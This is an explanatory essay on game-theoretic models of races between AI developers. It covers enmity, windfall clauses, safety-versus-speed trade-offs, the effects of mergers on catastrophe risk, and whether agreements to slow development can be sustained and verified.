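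Players may also want different things from the prize. Bloch and colleagues study a contest over policy in which each player has an ideal point on a line. For example, the line might run from 0 for very cautious AI development to 1 for very fast, with the ideals of A, B and C at 0, 0.5 and 1. An agreement among all three settles on 0.5. If A leaves, B and C support 0.75. A then risks a worse policy but gains a chance of getting exactly what it wants. In the model, players at the ends of the line always gain by leaving if the rest stay together but choose their efforts separately. The developers with the most extreme views, in either direction, are therefore the first place for a forecaster to look for a departure.

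### How much a developer minds a rival's win

In most of the contests so far, the losers get nothing. In practice, a developer may benefit from a rival's success or suffer from it. Let w be the value it puts on a rival's win, as a fraction of the value of its own. If it wins with chance p and spends x, its payoff is

Vp + wV(1 − p) − x = wV + (1 − w)Vp − x.

Effort does not affect the term wV, so the developer behaves as though the prize were (1 − w)V. Its effort is therefore proportional to 1 − w, the quantity that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity in their model of an AI race. The table shows the results for three equal developers, with a prize of 100 and r = 1.

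| w | Each spends | Each earns |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33.3 | −33.3 |
| 0 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 55.6 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 77.8 |

A higher w makes competition less wasteful, but it does not by itself make an agreement among all developers more stable. Suppose each developer also values its rivals' shares at w times their worth. Under an equal split, C then gains 11.1·(1 − w) by leaving if A and B stay together, which is 11.1 at w = 0 and 5.6 at w = 0.5. A higher w does, however, reduce the penalty needed to keep C in. A penalty of 6 would be enough at w = 0.5 but not at w = 0.

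Goodwill also has to be mutual. If A has w = 0.5 while B and C have w = 0, A's best choice is to spend nothing. B and C then each spend 25 and win half the time. A still gets 50 by its own valuation, but it has left the contest to the two developers that care most about winning. A safety-minded developer could make this mistake if it wrongly believes its rivals are equally careful.

Several things could raise or lower w between AI developers.

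If two developers would use advanced AI in similar ways, each loses little when the other wins. In the policy contest, w depends on how close two developers' ideal points are, so A may have a high w towards one rival and a low w towards another.

**Distrust and fear of domination.** Suppose A values B's victory at 60 if B keeps its promises and at −100 if B uses its power to dominate others. If A thinks the chance of domination is 20%, w is 0.28. At 50%, w is −0.2, and A spends more than it would if losing meant getting nothing. Inspections or public commitments could reduce A's spending without changing B's intentions, as long as A believes them.

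Rivals can share the prize through **cross-shareholdings**. If developer A owns 20% of developer B, B's success is worth up to 20% of the prize to A's shareholders. A then has less reason to outspend B, but B's incentives stay the same unless it also owns part of A. A stake shares only winnings that reach shareholders as money, so it does little for a minority owner that fears B's political or military power.

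Developers could commit in advance to share part of the prize if they win, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues propose such a promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). AI firms would commit to donate a significant part of any profits so large that they could come only from fundamental, economically transformative advances in AI. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm caused by the AI that produced the windfall.

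*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models the effect of donating part of the prize. The winner donates a share τ (tau), and each firm values a donated unit at d times a unit it keeps. If the prize is 1 and a loser's benefit without donations is w, the winner's benefit is (1 − τ) + τd and a loser's is (1 − τ)w + τd. The donation is worth τd to both, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 1 − w to (1 − τ)(1 − w).

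The same clause can apply to the plain contest among three equal developers. Suppose w is 0, all three pledge half the prize, and they value donations at 60% of money kept (d = 0.6). Each then spends 11.1 instead of 22.2, and its payoff rises from 11.1 to 35.6. In this contest, a joint pledge benefits the developers if d is above 0.11, because without one they spend most of the prize competing. But if shareholders place no value on the donations, the pledge makes them worse off.

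Each developer would still prefer that only the others signed. If B and C pledge half while A pledges nothing, A earns 39.1, more than the 35.6 it would earn by joining. B and C earn 20.9 each, more than they would earn without the clause, so A can expect them to keep their pledges. The same problem arises when one member leaves an agreement and the others stay in it.

Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. If A refused, all three would return to 11.1, so A should sign. A no longer has to guess how B and C would react, because the contract fixes the consequence of refusing. The clause also gives every developer a veto, including one with d below 0.11 or one that hopes to dominate the others.

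The paper's own model adds safety to the contest. Firms have different capabilities, and each can give up speed to make its system safer. The fastest firm wins, and its choice of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. In the central example, two firms have w = 0.5 and, by the model's formula, face a 23% risk of disaster. If both pledge the entire windfall, winning is worth no more than losing, so the winner chooses full safety. Both firms gain from this if they value a donated dollar at roughly 60% or more of a dollar kept. With five firms, the disaster risk without a clause is higher, at 45%, so firms should be willing to give up more for safety, and the required value falls to about a third.

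Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would abandon the clause once they learned who was ahead. They find that the leader would often still prefer the clause to having none, although it would want to weaken a strong one. They therefore conclude that an early pledge is credible. This argument covers only the period before anyone has won, because the winner no longer needs its rivals' restraint. If it has pledged the entire windfall and values donated money at 60% of money it keeps, breaking the pledge gains it 40 out of a prize of 100. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

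A promise to donate may be hard to enforce in court even against an ordinary defendant. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the usual way of calculating damages for breach of contract is unlikely to compensate the party owed the donation. Courts can sometimes order a party to do what it promised, but that remedy would be unavailable in a wide range of cases, which could leave the agreement "practically unenforceable". The parties could specify in the contract how to calculate damages, but according to *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, there is a significant risk that English courts would strike out such a term as a penalty. A law student wrote that paper and recommends getting a barrister's opinion, so the point is unsettled, but it is a reason to test the drafting before relying on it.

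*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that even if the winner pays, the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI firms and concentrate power in their hands. In the model, the donation narrows the gap between winning and losing only because it is worth the same to the winner and its rivals. If the winner's managers decide where the money goes, it is worth more to them than to their rivals, and the gap widens again. For a manager who owns few shares and would otherwise have to leave the profits to shareholders, the gap could be even wider than it would be without the clause. A clause meant to slow the race should therefore name an independent recipient before anyone knows who will win, preferably one with the money and the motive to sue.

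## Adding a shared catastrophe: how the number of developers changes speed and risk

Because an AI catastrophe could destroy every developer's stake, a developer that hurries keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. A merger can therefore do more than save the partners money. It can also change how fast everyone develops and how likely anyone is to survive and collect the prize.

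### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model of speed and safety that Bova and colleagues later used to study the windfall clause. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with enmity e values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e is 1 − w in the earlier notation.

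The maximum µ measures how much skill counts compared with shortcuts. At µ = 2, the largest possible skill gap between the best and worst teams is twice what any team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with chance 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But if it would have won anyway, which happens with chance 1/n, it has raised the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

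s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake the leader by setting its safety Δ below the leader's level, s, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

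The table shows the chance of disaster at µ = 2, according to the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams, and it is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. They note, however, that adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. When the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

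In the table, a removed team's people and computers go to no one else, whereas a merger combines them with another team's. The effect of a merger on risk depends on who merges. Suppose A, B and C have capabilities of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, everyone knows these values, and e is 1. A leads by 0.5, so it chooses a safety of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If A buys B and gains no capability, its lead over C is 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%. If B and C merge and reach 1.4, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%, so in this model a merger that helps the followers catch up is more dangerous than no merger.

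### How long a developer is willing to wait

Gan directly models labs' choice of speed during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

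Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. Delay reduces risk only if the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure.

Gan's condition for accepting a delay uses some letters that have meant other things so far:

- V is the value of a month, and no longer the prize. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, found by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe. A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so 1.39 corresponds to 75%.
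- r is the monthly discount rate, and no longer the decisiveness of a ratio-form contest. It measures how much a lab loses by receiving its reward a month later.
- N is the number of labs.
- κ is still the decisiveness of a difference-form contest, here measured per month of head start.
- π is the share of the labs' total value that goes only to the winner. The rest is business that each lab keeps whoever wins, as long as there is no catastrophe.

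Suppose a lab considers arriving a month later. Its own development accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by V/N. In return, the lab loses r from discounting and some of its chance of winning. In the difference form, a month changes a chance of p by about κp(1 − p), which is κ(N − 1)/N² when all the labs are level. The prize is worth Nπ times what each lab expects to receive, so the lost chance costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of that amount. The lab accepts the delay if

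V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, has a much lower threshold. If all the labs arrive a month later, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the labs together count the whole reduction in hazard, so they accept the delay if V ≥ r.

In Gan's main example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The racing labs' threshold is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, so the contest is only moderately decisive.

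| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

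The risk stops rising after four labs because they are already using all the compute that safety research leaves them.

The numbers are illustrative, and the row for three labs is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The other rows follow from the model. If the contest were half as decisive, three labs would face a risk of 49%. If safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, delay would only add exposure, and labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or under a common rule. The most important question about this model is therefore how much safety improves with time.

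A common rule still reduces risk when the starting risk is lower, but by less. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The main reason for racing also changes. At 75%, removing the contest alone would lower the risk to 12%, while making each lab take into account all the danger it creates would lower it only to 33%. Averaged over both orders of removing these two causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. At 25%, it accounts for 44%, so the danger to others that labs ignore matters more than the prize.

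Each lab in the model owns its own compute, so going from three labs to two removes a third of the industry's stock. A merged company would keep that compute, so the row for two labs does not describe a merger that pools it. With twice as much compute, a merged lab would finish in about 23 months instead of 28 if it used the same 11% share, or still in 28 months if it used half that share. The model doesn't require it to use the extra compute for speed, but Gan leaves out the investors and customers who might press it to.

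Gan also assumes that two labs create as much hazard as three labs moving at the same pace. If each lab is instead a separate source of danger, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 60%, even if the remaining labs don't change speed. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but each lab added, up to five, still raises the total risk.

### Restraint by one lab, more safety work and open source

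If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the limit under the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab pledges to cut its research to 10% instead, the risk is 68%.

If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. In the model with N developers, the rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins. This is always true with two developers, but with four the prize must be worth more than eight times that business. One developer's pledge to slow down is therefore more likely to spread in an industry with few developers.

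Racing also offsets part of any improvement in safety. Suppose every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%. Gan uses this result to argue that audits of safety work, such as those in a White House accord of September 2026, would not by themselves slow development.

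In ideal open source, every lab publishes each finding on capabilities immediately, so all the labs share one frontier. None can get ahead by doing more research, and each lab's research moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion. The condition becomes V ≥ r, so the labs slow to the common rule's pace without any agreement on speed. Real releases are far from this ideal. A lab that publishes late or keeps some research private regains a head start, and foreign rivals can use what it publishes.

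### A fixed pool of resources

When two developers merge, their people and chips usually stay in the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to this case by holding the industry's total resources fixed. In its model, firms race to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of being first. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This suggests that a merger which only combines existing resources lowers the risk.

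In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only below a critical market size. Above that size, firms still race even though competition has made AGI so unsafe that the expected value is negative.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, achieving AGI is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If extra competitors raise that chance to 60%, achieving AGI is worth 40 − 60 = −20. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −60, because it would suffer the catastrophe too. If five equal firms compete, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects 40/5 − 60 = −52, which is still better than leaving.

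Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the same critical size and more dangerous above it. A likely reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to survive to enjoy it, so it spends part of any extra money on safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors teach, concludes in its account of the work that limits on computing power can backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests there that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

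UChicago Harris also describes two remedies that do not change the number of firms. First, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down. This agrees with Gan's result for two labs, but not always with the result for more than two. Second, a government project that puts safety first could make private firms more careful. But the critical size argument implies that a new project has to be cautious enough to make up for adding another competitor.

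### Racing at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, isolates the reason why a larger catastrophe may not deter a race. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Let G be its value if it is safe, q the chance that it is safe, D the damage from a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first expects

qG − (1 − q)D − I,

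and the other expects

−(1 − q)D.

The expected damage is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better whenever qG exceeds I.

With G = 100, q = 0.6, I = 10 and D = 300, the first player expects −70 and the other −120. If the damage is ten times as large, they expect −1,150 and −1,200. The advantage of going first is 50 in both cases. With a damage of 300, AGI would have to be worth more than about 217 for deploying it to have a positive expected payoff, but the players would deploy at any value above 17. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the damage grows.

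A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of a safe AGI at 60% and its rival's at 50%, going first avoids expected damage of 0.1 × 300 = 30, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both players can believe they are the safer one, and then the more a player worries about a catastrophe, the harder it races.

Sharing the prize reduces the pressure. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 48% of the value of a safe AGI. This is close to an equal split, so a small donation from the winner would not be enough.

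Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy just as soon and just as unsafely. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the damage no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can hold if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The models differ mainly in whether a rival would respond to restraint. This question doesn't arise if the two players merge, because neither has a rival that could deploy first.

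### Deploying too early or too late

Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with the same firms maximising their joint profit, as they would under a single owner. Each can deploy its AI now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it first and decide later. A firm can withdraw an unsafe system, but only after it has done some harm.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that two firms' systems are both safe and a 30% chance that both are unsafe. A safe system earns 10 in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs its owner 30 if deployed in the first. Deploying early therefore loses 2 on average in the first period. Testing shows for certain by the second period whether the systems are safe, so if both firms wait, each expects 7. But if only one deploys early, it takes 15 of the 20 that safe systems earn in the second period, so it expects −2 + 10.5 = 8.5 and the other expects 3.5.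 If both deploy early, each expects 5.

Each firm does better by deploying early, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 7. A single owner would wait. In this example, the race happens only if the early firm can take more than about 12.9 of the 20. Choi and colleagues find that a race also becomes more likely when the two technologies are more alike, because the early firm's advantage is worth most when both systems turn out safe.

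Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose tests reveal nothing and an unsafe system costs its owner 50, so early deployment loses 8 on average. If neither firm has an advantage from going first, a firm that deploys early expects −8 + 7 = −1, while the other learns from the first firm's experience without bearing the early loss and expects 7. Neither goes first, although together they would gain 6 if one did. In the paper's version, competition can leave one firm or none deploying early when joint profit would be highest if both did. A merger would then bring deployment forward.

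As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, competing firms go from deploying too early to deploying too late. At the highest levels of risk, no firm deploys early, with or without competition, so a merger doesn't change the timing.

### When consolidation lowers the risk

The case for consolidation is strongest when a merger removes a close rival, adds no new resources to the industry and doesn't make the remaining developers more afraid of losing. In the extreme case of a single developer (N = 1), Gan's condition becomes V ≥ r, so the lab would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule, but it would still consider only its own losses. Choi and colleagues show that a single owner chooses the socially best timing only if the ratio of the harm it causes others to its own liability equals the ratio of the benefit it brings consumers to its own profit. Nothing guarantees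 that these ratios are equal when the possible harm is far greater than any company could pay.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race in which a merger may have no effect. Two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and each decides when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would go if it believed its rival would stay at its current level. These two limits are the same if a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same proportion however advanced the firm's own technology is, and the two firms then stop exactly where a monopolist would. A merger reduces the danger only if having a rival close behind makes further progress more profitable, or if firms cannot see each other stop.

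Concentrated power is the most serious objection to merging, and none of these models counts it as a loss. They measure only the chance of a technical catastrophe and the developers' own payoffs, so a company that avoids a catastrophe and then dominates everyone else has succeeded. Fear of such domination can also undo the safety benefit of merging. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 32% to 23% if enmity stays at 0.5 and everyone knows everyone's capability. But if the merger makes the remaining rival so afraid of losing that enmity rises to 1, the risk goes up to 42%. The merger increases the risk once enmity passes about 0.72. Outside control over how the winner may use its power would therefore make a merger safer, even if accidents are the only concern.

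A merged leader may also be faster. Its larger lead allows it to be careful, as the example of A buying B showed, but does not require it to be. In the fixed-pool model, consolidation shifts resources towards safety because the total stays the same. That result no longer applies if the merger attracts new investment or lets the partners attempt a training run that neither could afford alone. A regulator could ask the partners to commit their combined compute to a stated balance between capabilities and safety. Without such a condition, the regulator can infer little from the larger budget about whether risk will rise or fall.

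Fewer developers can also mean fewer independent attempts at safety. Suppose two teams each have a 60% chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of each other, and share what they find. Together they catch it 84% of the time. A merged company with one safety team would need that team to be much better than either of the original two to match this. Choi and colleagues similarly argue that after one firm has deployed, a second firm's experience still has some value to society, because the two technologies may fail in different ways. These benefits require developers to share results, which competitors may be reluctant to do. A merged company can also keep two safety teams. The safety loss from a merger comes from relying on a single method, so it is larger when the partners' technologies differ.

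Foreign rivals limit what any domestic merger can achieve. If the merged company slows down and a foreign developer does not, the outcome resembles Gan's case of restraint by one lab, in which most of the benefit disappears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. RAND's model of competition between countries similarly suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. A government might support a domestic merger for this reason. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the merger's effect on safety would depend on the country's position. Two merging companies that are already ahead would widen their lead and could be more cautious, while two that are behind would close the gap and leave the foreign leader less room for caution.

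## Checking whether rivals can keep an agreement to slow down

An agreement to stop competing would triple what each of three equal developers earns, but a developer that secretly keeps competing after the others stop can take the whole prize. Whether it cheats depends on how soon the others would notice, what they could do about it, and how much it cares about the future.

### Agreements in repeated contests

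Suppose n equal rivals compete for a new prize V in every period. They agree to spend nothing and draw lots for the prize, and if anyone breaks the agreement, they all compete in every later period. Let δ (delta), the weight on the next period, be what a payoff of 1 in that period is worth now. It is below 1 because the payoff comes later and there may be no next period.

A rival that keeps the agreement expects V/n in every period. A rival that breaks it wins V at almost no cost and then earns V/n² in each later period if r is 1. As an average per period, keeping the agreement is at least as good if

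V/n ≥ (1 − δ)V + δV/n²,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

Rivals can keep the agreement only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75 when there are three of them, or 0.67 when there are two. With three rivals, a prize of 100 and δ = 0.75, keeping the agreement is worth 133.3 to each rival over all periods. Breaking it is worth the same total, with 100 immediately and 33.3 from later periods.

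*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives the general rule for two sellers that fix prices. Each seller's patience must meet a threshold equal to the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff. An agreement among developers can therefore fail if even one of them is too impatient, perhaps because it is running out of money.

Rivals need less patience to keep the agreement when the punishment for breaking it is harsher. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each player's payoff in a ratio-form contest for any decisiveness r. With those payoffs, the patience threshold is n/(n + r) when r is below n/(n − 1). At or above that value, competition uses up the whole prize, and the threshold is the same as in an all-pay auction.

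| Decisiveness | Two rivals | Three rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| r = 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All-pay auction | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A modest agreement is much easier to keep than a complete one. If three rivals agree only to halve their spending, from 22.2 to 11.1, one that cheats can raise its payoff from 22.2 to no more than 27.9, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.34. In the price-fixing model, sellers also need more patience to sustain a higher price.

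Slow detection makes the agreement harder to keep. If the others need two periods to notice a breach, the cheat takes the prize twice before anyone punishes it. For three rivals to keep the agreement, δ² must then be at least 0.75, so δ must be at least 0.87.

The main objection to applying these thresholds to advanced AI is that the contest may end for good once someone wins. Suppose a payoff is worth 5% less if it comes a year later, and there is a 25% chance that one developer wins for good during the year. Then δ is about 0.71, which is too low to sustain an agreement among three rivals at r = 1 but just high enough in an all-pay auction. If cheating itself wins the final prize, there are no later rounds in which to punish it, so no amount of patience helps. An agreement over such a prize can hold only if the others can respond to cheating before it succeeds.

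### Racing and pacing in a single long race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which firms can respond to each other along the way. The model has four parts:

1. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.
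3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a rate at which disaster may strike and end their profits for good. At or below the threshold, there is no risk.
4. Until a disaster, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold both advance at speed g. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader eventually slows down or pauses to let it. A follower developing at full speed is therefore not breaking the agreement.

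Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ₀. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. Let r now be the discount rate, as in Gan's model, and not the decisiveness. Each unit of current profit is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them, and each unit is worth

1/(r + λ₀ − (α − β)).

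Both firms prefer pacing when

λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth they give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the hazard must be at least 0.05. If time is measured in years, that is about a 5% chance of disaster a year.

This condition determines what the two firms want jointly, but not what each will do. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, than it would if its rival slowed down too. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The table shows the results for α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.15, when each firm can immediately see the other's capability.

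| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

Between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms would rather pace, but they may still race because each expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples in this range, the leader is level with the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. Per unit of its current profit, the leader gets 0.345 by racing at once. If it paces, it gets 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

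The middle region is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. If α were 0.12 and β 0.02, the firms would still prefer pacing at hazards of 0.05 and above, but racing would stop being an equilibrium at 0.06.

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. This works even though the prize is won only once, provided each firm sees the other speed up immediately. A firm that cheats then gains no lead before its rival joins in, and ends up in the mutual race that both wanted to avoid.

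Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the upper one from 0.15 to 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10 moves from the middle region to the pacing-only region. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed.

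The agreement must also come early enough. If both firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause while safety catches up, and they remain at risk during the pause. At a hazard of 0.10, the formulas imply that the firms would rather keep racing if catching up takes more than about 3.2 years.

The most profitable agreement for the firms may not be the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing, provided that a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and the hazard reduce it. The example with a hazard of 0.10 meets that condition. A regulator should therefore not assume that a stable agreement keeps the firms within the threshold.

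### Hidden progress and slow detection

Developers usually have unreleased internal models. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. With a lag of one year and g = 0.5, the lead is half a year of full-speed development, and the firm keeps it even if the rival races from then on.

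With the same numbers as before, the formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can hold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 1.0 years |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

When firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, a short period of secrecy is enough to stop them from pacing. Any delay in observing a rival also makes mutual racing a possible equilibrium at every level of hazard, including levels where pacing would be the only equilibrium without a delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an embedded evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, report on their internal progress before release.

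The lags in the table are probably too generous. In the model, a hidden system creates no risk until its release, whereas a real one could cause harm inside the company. The model also lets a rival return to full speed as soon as it sees the breach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh also study slow detection. A firm's rival learns of its stop after a random delay and keeps advancing until then. If the delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. In the paper's example, the longest acceptable average delay is

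(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the hazard. With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, this comes to 15 units of time. The limit is so long because a successful joint stop is worth 10 per unit of current profit and racing only 1.2, so even a small chance of a joint stop is attractive.

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In the same example, if news takes two units of time on average to arrive, the outcome depends on how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. From 9% to 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, endless racing between two willing firms becomes unlikely. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extreme hazard, and they would not apply to a milder one.

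Detecting a rival's stop sooner can weaken an agreement to slow down, unless detection is very fast. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, quick detection tempts each to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. When a firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, a joint stop can work if the average detection delay is more than 2.3 units, but fails if the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3. Below 0.56, a firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. An agreement that depends on a simultaneous stop should therefore include a way to confirm both stops together, not just faster reports afterwards.

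### How people and language models play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used data from 338 in the main analysis. Paired participants played rival companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

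The company further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and if they tied, each won 50. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of its choices that were Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Small breaches are very tempting in this game. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player always chooses Safe. A rival that also always chooses Safe earns 59. If it chooses Unsafe just once, it wins outright but runs a 10% risk of a setback, so its expected payoff is about 99. If it always chooses Unsafe, its expected payoff is only 12. An inspector looking for reckless development could therefore miss a single Unsafe choice, the breach with the highest expected payoff.

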